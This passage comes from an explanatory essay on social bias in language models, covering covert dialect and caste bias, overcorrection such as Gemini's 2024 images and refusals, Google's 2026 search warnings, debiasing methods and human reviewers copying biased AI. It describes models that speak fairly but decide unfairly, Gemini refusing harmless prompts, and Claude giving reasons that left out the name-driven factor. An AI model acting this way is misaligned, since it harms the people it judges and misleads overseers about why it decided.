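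The dialect also affected decisions. Overall, the models convicted 68.7 percent of hypothetical defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When choosing between life imprisonment and death in murder cases, the models chose death for 27.7 percent of the African American English speakers and 22.8 percent of the standard English speakers. Courts do not decide cases this way, but an employer's software could easily read an applicant's own writing.

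To study the effect of training on human feedback, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received it. The newer model's open statements about Black people were more favourable, but its covert stereotypes had not improved. This is the result to expect from the salary example if raters had seen many insults and few judgements about dialect. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. It still fits the earlier finding that post-training left the internal basis of a small model's bias largely intact.

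Hofmann and colleagues also report that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any recorded experimentally among Americans, and closest to those from before the civil rights movement. This doesn't establish that the models greatly amplify human bias, because the two were measured differently. The models judged tweets, while people chose adjectives for a named group, and some may have hidden their views. A fair comparison would require giving today's Americans the same pairs of texts.

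### Matching words to names

Xuechunzi Bai, whose village game featured earlier, and colleagues found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They tested eight models on 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion and health. In their word association test, a model receives two names or groups and a list of words, and has to put one of the two beside each word. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the test, gives the scoring rule:

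score = (share of one set of words matched as the stereotype predicts) + (the same share for the other set) − 1.

If a model puts "Ben" beside eight of ten career words and "Julia" beside nine of ten family words, it scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A model that answers at random or always writes "Ben" scores about 0. The models showed little bias on standard tests with direct questions about groups, but clear bias on this word test. When Bai's team had models make relative decisions, such as which of two people should study science, the choices also tended to follow the stereotypes.

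The word test is less like the human Implicit Association Test than it seems. The human test measures speed because people find it hard to control how fast they respond. A model has no deadline and could split the words evenly. It might also answer as if the aim were to guess the conventional match, and a person with no prejudice could get a high score that way. The model's decisions are better evidence of a risk to users, since someone might act on them.

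Messi Lee and the psychologist Calvin Lai came closer to the human test by studying reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their study, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), uses the number of tokens in those steps as a rough counterpart of reaction time. Most of the models they tested needed more tokens to sort words against a common association than in line with it. A model can therefore complete both tasks correctly and still process them differently. Extra tokens don't necessarily mean prejudice, because a model may also write more when the instruction is unusual or when it discusses whether the task is offensive.

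Reasoning can also change the answer itself. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* compared models with reasoning switched on and off, using only the stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in Bai's study, and found that reasoning reduced bias selectively. If a few sentences of reasoning can lower a bias score, the model has some control over the association, whereas psychologists think some human associations are beyond a person's control.

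### Acting a part

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, looked for hidden bias in role play. They had six models invent characters of a given gender, race or political ideology, 100 for each, and then decide what each character would do. In one scenario the character learns of a possible flood and must evacuate or stay. In another, the character trains to be an astronaut or a plumber. The team measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a given choice:

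gap = highest group rate − lowest group rate.

If 90 percent of the women, 85 percent of the non-binary characters and 70 percent of the men evacuate, the gap is 20 percentage points. The team then asked the same models directly which group an evacuee probably belonged to, and allowed "unknown" as an answer.

The role play showed significant gaps in nearly every case. More advanced models showed smaller gaps when asked directly and larger ones in the role play. This looks like concealment but may not be, because the direct measure excludes "unknown" answers. A model that has learned to answer "unknown" whenever a question mentions gender will seem unbiased, even if its gender associations have not changed.

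The gaps in the role play also may not all be prejudice. Li and colleagues compared them with published studies of real people and found that they mostly ran in the same direction but were much larger. If women do evacuate more often, a simulation should show it. The exaggeration is more clearly a fault, and it is similar to what happened with the simulated survey respondents, whose politics explained too much of their answers.

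In *Sima Aunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) audited how models judge marriage matches when caste is stated openly. They took real profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com and varied each candidate across five castes and five income brackets. They then asked models from five families, including GPT, Gemini and the Indian BharatGPT, to take the viewpoint of a prospective bride or groom of a stated caste and rate each match out of 10 for social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility.

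The models rated matches within a caste up to about 30 percent higher than matches between castes (7.8 rather than 6, for example). Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew. At equal distance, the models generally preferred the higher-caste candidate, and Dalits, historically called untouchable, received an additional penalty. Models evidently still ranked a caste last even when safeguards sometimes stopped them from calling it "polluted".

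These ratings might be accurate predictions. Naik and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which only about 5 percent of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, and such couples sometimes face violence. A model can't accurately predict how well a family would accept a Dalit son-in-law without describing prejudice. But a matchmaking service that sorted candidates by these ratings would help enforce the caste hierarchy they reflect. The audit is weaker evidence of concealment than the dialect study because Naik and colleagues asked the models to apply other people's standards.

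### When the correction overshoots

Post-training can also push a model past equality. Suppose a pretrained model writes a child who loves football as a boy 70 percent of the time, and raters slightly prefer the answer with a girl. With λ at 1, a one-point advantage for the girl lowers the share of boys to 46 percent, and a two-point advantage lowers it to 24. This can happen without anyone intending it, because raters compare two answers at a time and never see the overall share.

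Raluca Alexandra Fulgu and Valerio Capraro looked for such an effect in 2024, in experiments that Maier (2026) describes in *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*. They wrote 17 pairs of childlike sentences. In each pair, one sentence had a feminine theme, such as a doll, and the other a masculine one, such as a Superman figure. They added three control pairs, asked GPT models to imagine the writer of each sentence, and repeated every question ten times. Their index is 0 if the model always assigns the writer the stereotypical gender and 1 if it always assigns the opposite one.

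| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

A model that chose between boys and girls at random would score about 0.5 in both columns, so GPT-3.5 was close to neutral about Superman and strongly stereotyped about dolls. Calling this a reversal is a little misleading, although GPT-3.5 did reverse the stereotype for individual sentences. It gave a girl's name to the writer of a sentence about practising football all ten times. The newer models were also more conventional about masculine themes, and GPT-4o assigned roughly three-quarters of those sentences to boys.

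Fulgu and Capraro attribute the asymmetry to training for inclusivity. GPT-3.5 attributed a sentence about drawing a boy with blonde curls to a girl nine times out of ten, and when asked why, it mentioned diversity in five of those nine cases. But a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence, and the study did not compare the models before and after post-training. The asymmetry could have come from ordinary text. Many parents are happy for a daughter to play football but uneasy when a son plays with dolls, so a model could learn from text reflecting these attitudes that playing with dolls indicates a child's gender and playing football does not.

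In the second set of experiments, GPT-4 rated how far it agreed, from 1 to 7, with harming someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It rated harassing a woman 1.00 every time, and harassing a man 3.34 on average. Killing one person scored 3.61, so GPT-4 rated it more acceptable than harassing a woman. A further experiment compared abuse with torture.

| Act | Woman | Man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
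| Abuse | 1.00 | 4.20 | −3.20 |
| Torture | 4.25 | 4.74 | −0.49 |

The gender gap is 2.71 points larger for abuse than for torture, though torture is surely worse. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rank the violations by severity, it put killing first, then torture, abuse and harassment, and made no distinction by gender. Maier takes this contrast as a sign that the bias is implicit.

A plausible explanation is that "harass" and "abuse" suggest sexual violence when the victim is a woman, and developers train models to reject anything that seems to approve of it. "Torture" doesn't suggest this as strongly. Human attitudes may contribute too, since Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2016 that people were less willing to hurt women than men for money. A bias in favour of women can therefore come from old-fashioned attitudes. In some hiring tests, models also favour women and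 Black applicants, but this is not a general rule. The six models in the animal-story experiment that UW News reported made almost none of their characters female.

### Google's image generator in 2024

The best-known overcorrection happened in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and it drew some of them as Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Gemini also drew American founding fathers who weren't White and refused some requests for pictures of White people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, then restored the feature in a limited form that August.

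Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless prompts. "Tuning" could mean further training or automatic changes to users' prompts, so this may not have been a failure of post-training in the strict sense. The pictures did not come from prejudice in the training data, which would be very unlikely to produce Black men in the Wehrmacht. The aim of showing a range of people reflected a human value, and it was reasonable for a request such as "a doctor" but wrong for one about German soldiers in 1943.

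### Google's search answers in August 2026

In August 2026 Google faced the opposite complaint. When people typed that they were alone with someone, its AI search features gave different advice depending on the nationality or religion they named. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported this on August 20. Three days later the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video that went viral. According to *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), Google's summary advised users alone with an Italian to enjoy that person's charm while listening to their intuition, but it soon gave the number for the police to users alone with an Algerian.

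Several people then ran their own tests. Bhaskar Mitra, who researches search systems in Montreal, describes his in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026). The newspaper Charente Libre tried a series of nationalities in French, and *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026) reports the answers. Capoccia (2026) reports in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* that the fact-checking site Facta tried about 45 in Italian on August 26 and 27.

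| Test | Warned of danger or gave emergency numbers | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra, English | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Charente Libre, French | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian | Spanish, French, Mexican, Salvadoran |
| Facta, Italian | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian, Christian, White | Indian, Chinese, Israeli, German, Muslim, Black |

Google offered a phrase for inviting a Spaniard for a coffee or a beer, suggested talking about volcanoes with a Salvadoran, and warned against sharing bank details with a Nigerian, though the user had not mentioned money. The answers about religion and race are the hardest to reconcile. Mitra notes that results almost certainly vary with the user's location and the time, and Google may draw its answers at random from the model's probabilities. Google may also have changed the system between the tests. Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige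 busca com IA*, reported a correction by August 25, but Capoccia still found the warnings about five nationalities afterwards.

The answers about nationality look like local prejudice. Albanians appear among the five in Italian, and Italy has a long history of hostility towards Albanian immigrants. When Facta reversed the genders, the system warned men only about Albanian women. English-speaking users had reported warnings about Indian and Chinese people, but Facta got no warnings about either group in Italian. The problem extended beyond Google. Saliou found that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all tended to favour the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones, and that all three presented Roma people as dangerous. These tests were small, and few show how often an answer would recur.

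Safety training probably contributed to the form of the answers. "I am alone with a Moroccan" contains no threat, yet in Facta's tests the system responded to such sentences about the five nationalities with an identical message, which gave the emergency number and a helpline for victims of violence and stalking. That looks like a stock response for users in danger. If so, developers trained the system to protect such users, and a prejudice learned from text influenced when it gave that response. More emphasis on safety could then make the treatment of Moroccans worse. This is a guess from the outputs, since search summaries also draw on web pages and Google has not shown which part of the system was responsible.

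### Is this like human implicit bias?

Psychologists' distinction between explicit and implicit attitudes can describe a model that speaks fairly but acts unfairly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) traces the distinction to Patricia Devine, who argued in 1989 that people regulate their explicit attitudes by social norms and personal values while stereotypes operate automatically, and to Anthony Greenwald, who worked on implicit social cognition in the 1990s. Like people, a language model first picks up associations from its culture and later learns what is acceptable to say.

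The resemblance is weaker in motive. A person who denies a prejudice may be lying, deceiving themselves, or sincerely rejecting a reaction they can't help. We don't need any of these explanations for a model, because raters rewarded polite answers to questions about race but hardly anyone rewarded fair answers to questions about a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues write that models learn to "superficially conceal" racism, but training that covered too few kinds of questions would be enough to explain their results.

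A psychoanalyst might compare the result to repression, in which a forbidden feeling persists and finds another outlet. If the analogy holds, stronger training against insults should *increase* the covert bias. If the training merely fails to reach the covert bias, that bias should stay the same. The GPT-3 comparison fits the second possibility better. The larger hidden gaps in Li's more advanced models could be evidence for the first, but those models also differed in size and training text. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to take one pretrained model, vary only the strength of the training against insults, and measure both open and covert bias.

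Implicit bias is an uncertain concept even in humans. In a 2013 review of many studies, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found that scores on the Implicit Association Test correlated with discrimination at only about 0.15. A model's word associations might predict its decisions better or worse than that, so auditors should test the decisions themselves.

### Whose values does a reversal show?

An overcorrected model fails the test of direction, which is a problem for the view that a model simply projects the prejudices in its corpus. A defender of that view can reply that the model has instead taken on the values of the people who rate its outputs and write its principles. That is probably right in many cases, but it makes the theory too easy to defend, because any result can be said to reflect somebody's values unless the theorist says in advance whose values count.

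One way to do this is to add a term to the earlier equation:

m = α + βc + γv + ε,

where v is the gap that raters and written rules reward on a given kind of prompt, and γ is how strongly the model responds to it. In the dialect study, v seems to have opposed the corpus when the prompt named Black people and to have been near zero when it only quoted their dialect. In an overcorrection, γv is larger than βc and has the opposite sign. Researchers can estimate v without looking at the model's output at all, by counting how often raters preferred an answer with a woman in it to an otherwise similar one with a man.

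Even a good estimate of v would not explain the Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Neither the public nor Google's staff wanted those pictures, and the system could have produced them without any rater ever approving one. The staff's values explain why the system favoured variety, but it applied that preference to pictures of 1943 because of an engineering failure.

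## What can be repaired in the data and in the model?

Besides post-training, developers can try to reduce bias by editing the text before a model learns from it or by altering the numbers inside a finished model. Each remedy assumes something about where the bias comes from, but it can work even when the assumption is wrong. For example, adding documents about well-behaved AI improved models' choices, whether or not stories about evil machines had caused the bad ones.

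### Rebalancing and swapping words

If bias comes from faults in the data, one way to reduce it is to rebalance the data, either by reweighting it or by collecting more text about a rare group. A related method, counterfactual data augmentation, swaps the group terms in each sentence and trains the model on both versions, such as "He is an engineer" and "She is an engineer".

Suppose 800 of 1,000 sentences about engineers use "he" and 200 use "she". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 1,000 of each. The gap in the corpus, c, falls from 60 points to zero, and a model that fits the text perfectly will have no preference between the pronouns. This works whether the original 800 came from poor sampling or from a profession that is four-fifths male, so the method also suits the social-reflection account. Unlike weighting, which can produce any share a developer wants,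 swapping always produces an even split.

Swapping also creates false sentences. A history of the campaign for women's votes becomes one about men who were not allowed to vote, and medical texts describe pregnant men. A careful developer would exempt such sentences, but somebody has to decide which ones. The software also swaps only the words on its list. If the list leaves out first names, the model can still learn to associate engineering with men from the many engineers in the data who have male names.

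Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, point out that methods like these are expensive because they need large datasets and a full round of training. They also can't help when the bias didn't come from text. In the hiring game with invented villages, there was nothing to swap, and a reward for exploring worked better.

### What filtering costs

Developers who filter training data assume that much of the bias comes from bad text that software can recognise. Leaving out whole sources such as Reddit had mixed results, as we saw, and filters can also harm the groups they are meant to protect. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the obscenity list used to filter C4 removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

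The list also changed the remaining dialect. Deas and colleagues found that leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature of African American Language before filtering and far less common afterwards. The list removed many offensive texts, but native speakers still thought that 24.5 percent of the remaining dialect texts reinforced stereotypes. They hardly agreed on which ones.

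An older experiment shows how a similar problem arises when developers clean up the model instead of the corpus. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, made GPT-2 less toxic in several ways, such as training it further on harmless comments or steering its output away from anything a toxicity classifier disliked. They then measured its perplexity on tweets:

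perplexity = 2^(average loss in bits).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method had adjustable strength. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

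Xu and colleagues blame the classifiers' training data. Raters who didn't know the dialect had marked harmless sentences as toxic. Many of the truly toxic comments attacked minorities, so the classifiers came to associate the names of those minorities with toxicity. The remedy therefore introduced a new bias from the people who labelled its data. GPT-2 is very old and a ratio of 400 is an extreme case, but most of the newer filters that Deas's team tested were also biased against the dialect.

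Filtering may even make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of clean text from C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction as it generates text, to steer the models away from toxicity. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on a scale from 0 to 100, according to an automatic scorer.

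| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10 percent from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model that had read 4chan was worse if left alone but much better after steering. Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores ideas. It has more features to represent than it has room for, so their directions overlap. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions, each of length 1, then the overlap of feature i is

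largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j.

In a toy network, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with other features. A model trained on little abusive text may likewise represent toxicity in a direction close to that of something harmless, so steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs the harmless feature. With more examples of abuse, toxicity gets its own direction.

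The column for weak steering is the better evidence, because weak steering barely reduced the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text, while strong steering noticeably damaged it. Preference training, a common form of post-training, also worked better on the 4chan model, reducing the score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the other model. Training on good examples gained little from the 4chan data. The advantage shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

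These results fit the experiment in which including text about badly behaved AI throughout training made models easier to correct. But they come from very small models, with two training runs for each mixture. Toxicity is only part of social bias, and a polite recommendation to pay a woman less would score close to zero on that measure. The approach also depends on the steering staying on, because anyone who can switch it off gets the more toxic model.

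### Taking gender out of word vectors

Other remedies leave the data alone and treat the bias as a part of the model that developers can find and remove. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with word vectors. They found a direction, g, that separates male words from female ones, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", scaled to length 1. They then removed that component from every word that isn't about gender by definition:

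w′ = w − (w · g) g.

Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for everything else. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.9) and "captain" is (0.6, −0.8). The correction sets the first number to zero, which gives (0, 0.8), (0, 0.9) and (0, −0.8). Each word is now equally close to "he" and "she", but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

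Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in real vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, by the original measure, and had a program sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched gender 99.9 percent of the time before the correction and 92.5 percent afterwards. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words predicted the original gender leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent before the correction. The classifier's accuracy stayed higher with a second method, which tried to confine gender to one coordinate during training.

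Some of the remaining gender associations were not prejudice. The most female words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", which would lose part of their meaning if their vectors had no trace of gender. But Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry is justified. A hiring program trained on biased records could still favour words that cluster with men, even though the vectors would pass the standard test for gender bias.

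Newer methods still have this problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried to switch the gender in the internal states of Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters. A standard technique made the model favor words of the new gender 92.6 percent of the time, but a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender from the altered states with 99.3 percent accuracy. The paper's own method made the switch 99.2 percent of the time and lowered recovery accuracy to 63.3 percent, compared with 78.1 percent in the unaltered model. It also lowered the accuracy of recovering the person's profession by 6.7 percentage points. This sizeable loss suggests that the model stores gender and occupation partly in the same place.

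### Editing a model that screens applicants

An employer may not care whether gender can be recovered from a model, so long as it doesn't affect who gets an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025) aimed at that narrower goal in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

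Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10 percent. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. They suspected that the talk of diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't explain the gaps either. In 63 cases Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and it never mentioned race or gender as a reason.

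To remove the gaps, they edited the models' internal states. From a separate set of invented scenarios they calculated the average state for each group, and from the difference between the averages a direction u of length 1 for race and another for gender. If r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' averages, the midpoint along u is

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u),

and the program changes each state v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

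If White-sounding names average 3 on the race direction and Black-sounding names average 1, then the midpoint, b, is 2, and the program sets every applicant's value on that direction to 2 in every layer of the model and at every token.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. It lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. Since the race direction came from unrelated scenarios, this is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, which deleting names would not have prevented.

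This remedy has the advantage of not depending on any account of where the bias came from, since later audits disagree even about its direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused the résumés on seven models and had software propose and test possible biases. Where it found hidden gaps by race or gender, they were about 3 to 5 points and again favoured women and Black applicants. It also found preferences nobody had thought to look for, such as one for Spanish-speaking applicants.

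*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants with Black and White names. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points economists had found among big American employers. None of the later models significantly favoured White applicants, and most favoured Black ones, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think developers first overcorrected and then improved their methods. That is plausible, but their prompt didn't describe the company's culture or strictly limit how many applicants to select, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps when they added such details.

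*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a different pattern in six small open models. They gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and gave non-White candidates lower scores when it asked for "seamless cultural fit". The gender result partly reflects the jobs themselves, because the advertisements with competitive wording also had titles such as Regional Director. Still, an employer who corrected for a bias in favour of women might make these models more biased. In principle, moving everyone to the midpoint avoids that risk.

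Instructing a model takes less work than editing it and doesn't require access to its internals, which outside users of most commercial models lack. But telling a model to ignore information is a poor substitute for withholding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested instructions to ignore race and gender, or to guess what the model would have decided without knowing them. These instructions mostly narrowed the gaps between groups but did not make the decisions blind to race and gender, since the answers moved further from those the same models gave when that information was left out.

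A model can also rate people differently internally even when its output looks fair. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found an internal direction that separates statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from those of a beginner. A user's race or gender changed where the model placed them along this direction, even when it hardly changed the complexity of the model's answers. Pushing the smallest model towards "expert" raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. This shows that the internal rating can affect hiring, but not that the differences between groups are large enough to do so. The differences also did not always follow the usual stereotypes. For example, one model rated Black, Hispanic and low-income users relatively highly.

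### Side effects on other groups

Repairing one bias can disturb another. Chand and colleagues applied four techniques to ten models of up to seven billion parameters, aiming each time at gender, race, religion or profession, and then tested all four. They used StereoSet, which also checks whether a model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one. If L is the percentage of sensible choices and S the percentage of stereotyped ones, the combined score is

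L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a correction lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 75, the score falls to 67.5, because the loss of coherence (L) outweighs the reduction in bias (S).

Only 20.6 percent of the 160 attempts significantly improved the combined score for the bias they targeted. The score significantly worsened in 31.5 percent of the checks on other biases. Subtracting a bias direction near the end of the network, much as Bolukbasi did with words, reduced the targeted stereotypes in only 35 percent of attempts. Editing the model's parameters reduced them in 72.5 percent, but the results were very uneven. Chand and colleagues think models store race, religion and gender in overlapping ways because people write about them together.

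The models were old and small, and the religion test had only 78 items, so some of the apparent damage may be noise. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) also found that several older techniques improved one bias measure and worsened another. But overlap between biases can also help, because a repair aimed at one can reduce others. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used three questions on race and problem-solving to locate neurons that respond to questions about bias, then strengthened those neurons. This also reduced stereotypes that were not in the questions. Neurons found with questions on race worked about as well against gender bias as those found with questions on gender.

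### Which kind of equality?

All these tests measure models against an assumed target. In StereoSet, an ideal model chooses the stereotype exactly half the time, and in the hiring audits, identical résumés should get identical answers. The second target is easy to defend, but it doesn't settle what to do when the groups of applicants differ.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 60 are qualified. In group B, 30 are, perhaps because fewer people in group B could afford the training. A screening program accepts 80 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones in each group.

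| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and accepted | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 4 | 7 |
| Total accepted | 52 | 31 |

The two groups have equal error rates, but group B's acceptance rate is only 60 percent of group A's. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice, an acceptance rate below 80 percent of the majority's is initial evidence of discrimination.

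To accept 52 people from each group, the employer would need 21 more from group B. Group B has only 6 qualified people left, so at least 15 of the 21 would be unqualified. The program would then accept at least 22 of the 70 unqualified people in group B, or 31 percent, compared with 10 percent in group A. The employer could instead reject 21 more people from group A, but at least 17 of them would be qualified.

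No cleverer program can avoid this. If t is the acceptance rate for qualified people, f the rate for unqualified people, and q the share of a group that is qualified, then

acceptance rate = t q + f (1 − q).

When t and f are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

difference in acceptance = (t − f)(q_A − q_B).

The difference here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if t equals f, in which case the program can't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

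The example contains a second conflict. Of the people the program accepts, 92 percent are qualified in group A but only 77 percent in group B, so acceptance is weaker evidence of qualification in group B. In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, Xiang (2024) describes the general result that when the groups' underlying rates differ, a score can't both be well calibrated and have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. This is part of why ProPublica and its critics disagreed about whether the same COMPAS scores were fair.

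Which kind of equality to prefer depends partly on where the 60 and the 30 come from. If biased examiners decided who was qualified, the true numbers may be closer together, and the kinds of equality may conflict less than they seem to. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a similar argument about arrest records. If the numbers are accurate, an employer who wants equal acceptance rates has to treat equally qualified people differently. Xiang warns that American courts, which have turned against race-conscious university admissions, might find such corrections illegal.

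### How many of the engineers should be women?

In the earlier test of an image generator, women were 10 percent of the engineers it drew when the prompt didn't mention gender. Suppose women are 20 percent of the profession. The developer could aim for 20 percent, for an equal share, or for no default.

The argument for 20 percent is that the pictures would then accurately reflect the profession, which matters if someone is illustrating an article about engineering today. But the figure differs between countries and branches of engineering, and it may itself be the result of unfair exclusion. Most people who ask for "an engineer" also aren't asking for pictures that match a statistic.

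Showing equal numbers of men and women avoids suggesting that engineers are normally men. Xiang raises a similar concern about generators that always draw a CEO as a man, because the pictures may end up in films and advertisements and strengthen the stereotype. But evenly mixed pictures could give the impression that women no longer face any obstacle in engineering. It is also unclear how far to extend the principle. Equal shares are simple enough for two genders, but equal shares for every ethnic group would make small groups look much larger than they are.

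Without a default gender, the model would have to ask the user or hide the engineer's gender, for example by drawing the engineer from behind in a helmet. Asking is reasonable for a single picture but becomes tiresome over a hundred. Avoiding gender also has a drawback, as seen in the animal stories, which had almost no female characters.

When a prompt gives no details, showing each group about equally often seems the most defensible choice, since the user has left the matter open and neither answer is wrong. If the prompt names a place or a period, the picture should follow the historical record, as it should have for the German soldiers of 1943. People who think a picture should show what is typical will disagree, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

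Raising the share of women from 10 percent to 20 takes much the same engineering as raising it to 50. The odds of drawing a woman have to be multiplied by 2.25 in the first case and by 9 in the second. The slogan that bias is "not a bug to be fixed" is half right, because it is difficult to choose between those targets, but it is wrong about what engineers can achieve. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated gaps of more than 10 points, and a new prediction target removed most of the racial bias from the health-care software. But in both cases people had already agreed on what the system should do, which was to treat identical résumés alike in the first and to find the sickest patients in the second.

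Even the résumé edit involved a choice. Karvonen and Marks moved every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups. Moving everyone to the Black or the White average would also have given identical résumés identical answers, but it would probably have changed how many people were invited to an interview.

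## What has to change outside the model, and who is responsible?

Companies that screen applicants with AI usually leave the final decision to a person. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer notices and resists the software's bias, so the paper tests whether people do.

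### Do reviewers catch the bias?

In the 2025 experiment, 528 people in the United States chose applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, they read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were men with equally good work histories, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified.

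In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had set. For "moderate" bias, the researchers copied the preferences of three real language models or reversed them. For "severe" bias, they recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to choose three of four qualified applicants, which meant taking two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the White applicants got two of the three places in high-status jobs.

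| Recommendations | AI favoured White applicants | People favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 percent |
| Neutral | 50 percent | 49 percent |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74 percent | 75 percent |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100 percent | 90 percent |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26 percent | 25 percent |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0 percent | 9 percent |

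People showed no clear racial preference when they chose alone, but copied a moderate AI bias almost exactly. At a rate of 75 percent, a White applicant has an 87.5 percent chance of an interview, compared with 62.5 percent for an equally qualified applicant from the other group. The second figure is 71 percent of the first, which would fail the four-fifths rule. When the bias was extreme, participants pushed back, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues write, but only about one time in ten.

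Participants who called the software's recommendations poor were still strongly influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against White applicants, these participants favoured White applicants for high-status jobs less often, by about 45 percentage points.

The study's design probably made people more likely to follow the AI than they would be at work. The four serious candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and nobody had to work with the person they chose. A recruiter might resist a recommendation to hire someone clearly worse. But real recruiters also have to compare many similar résumés in little time, and a small bias in the software matters most under those conditions.

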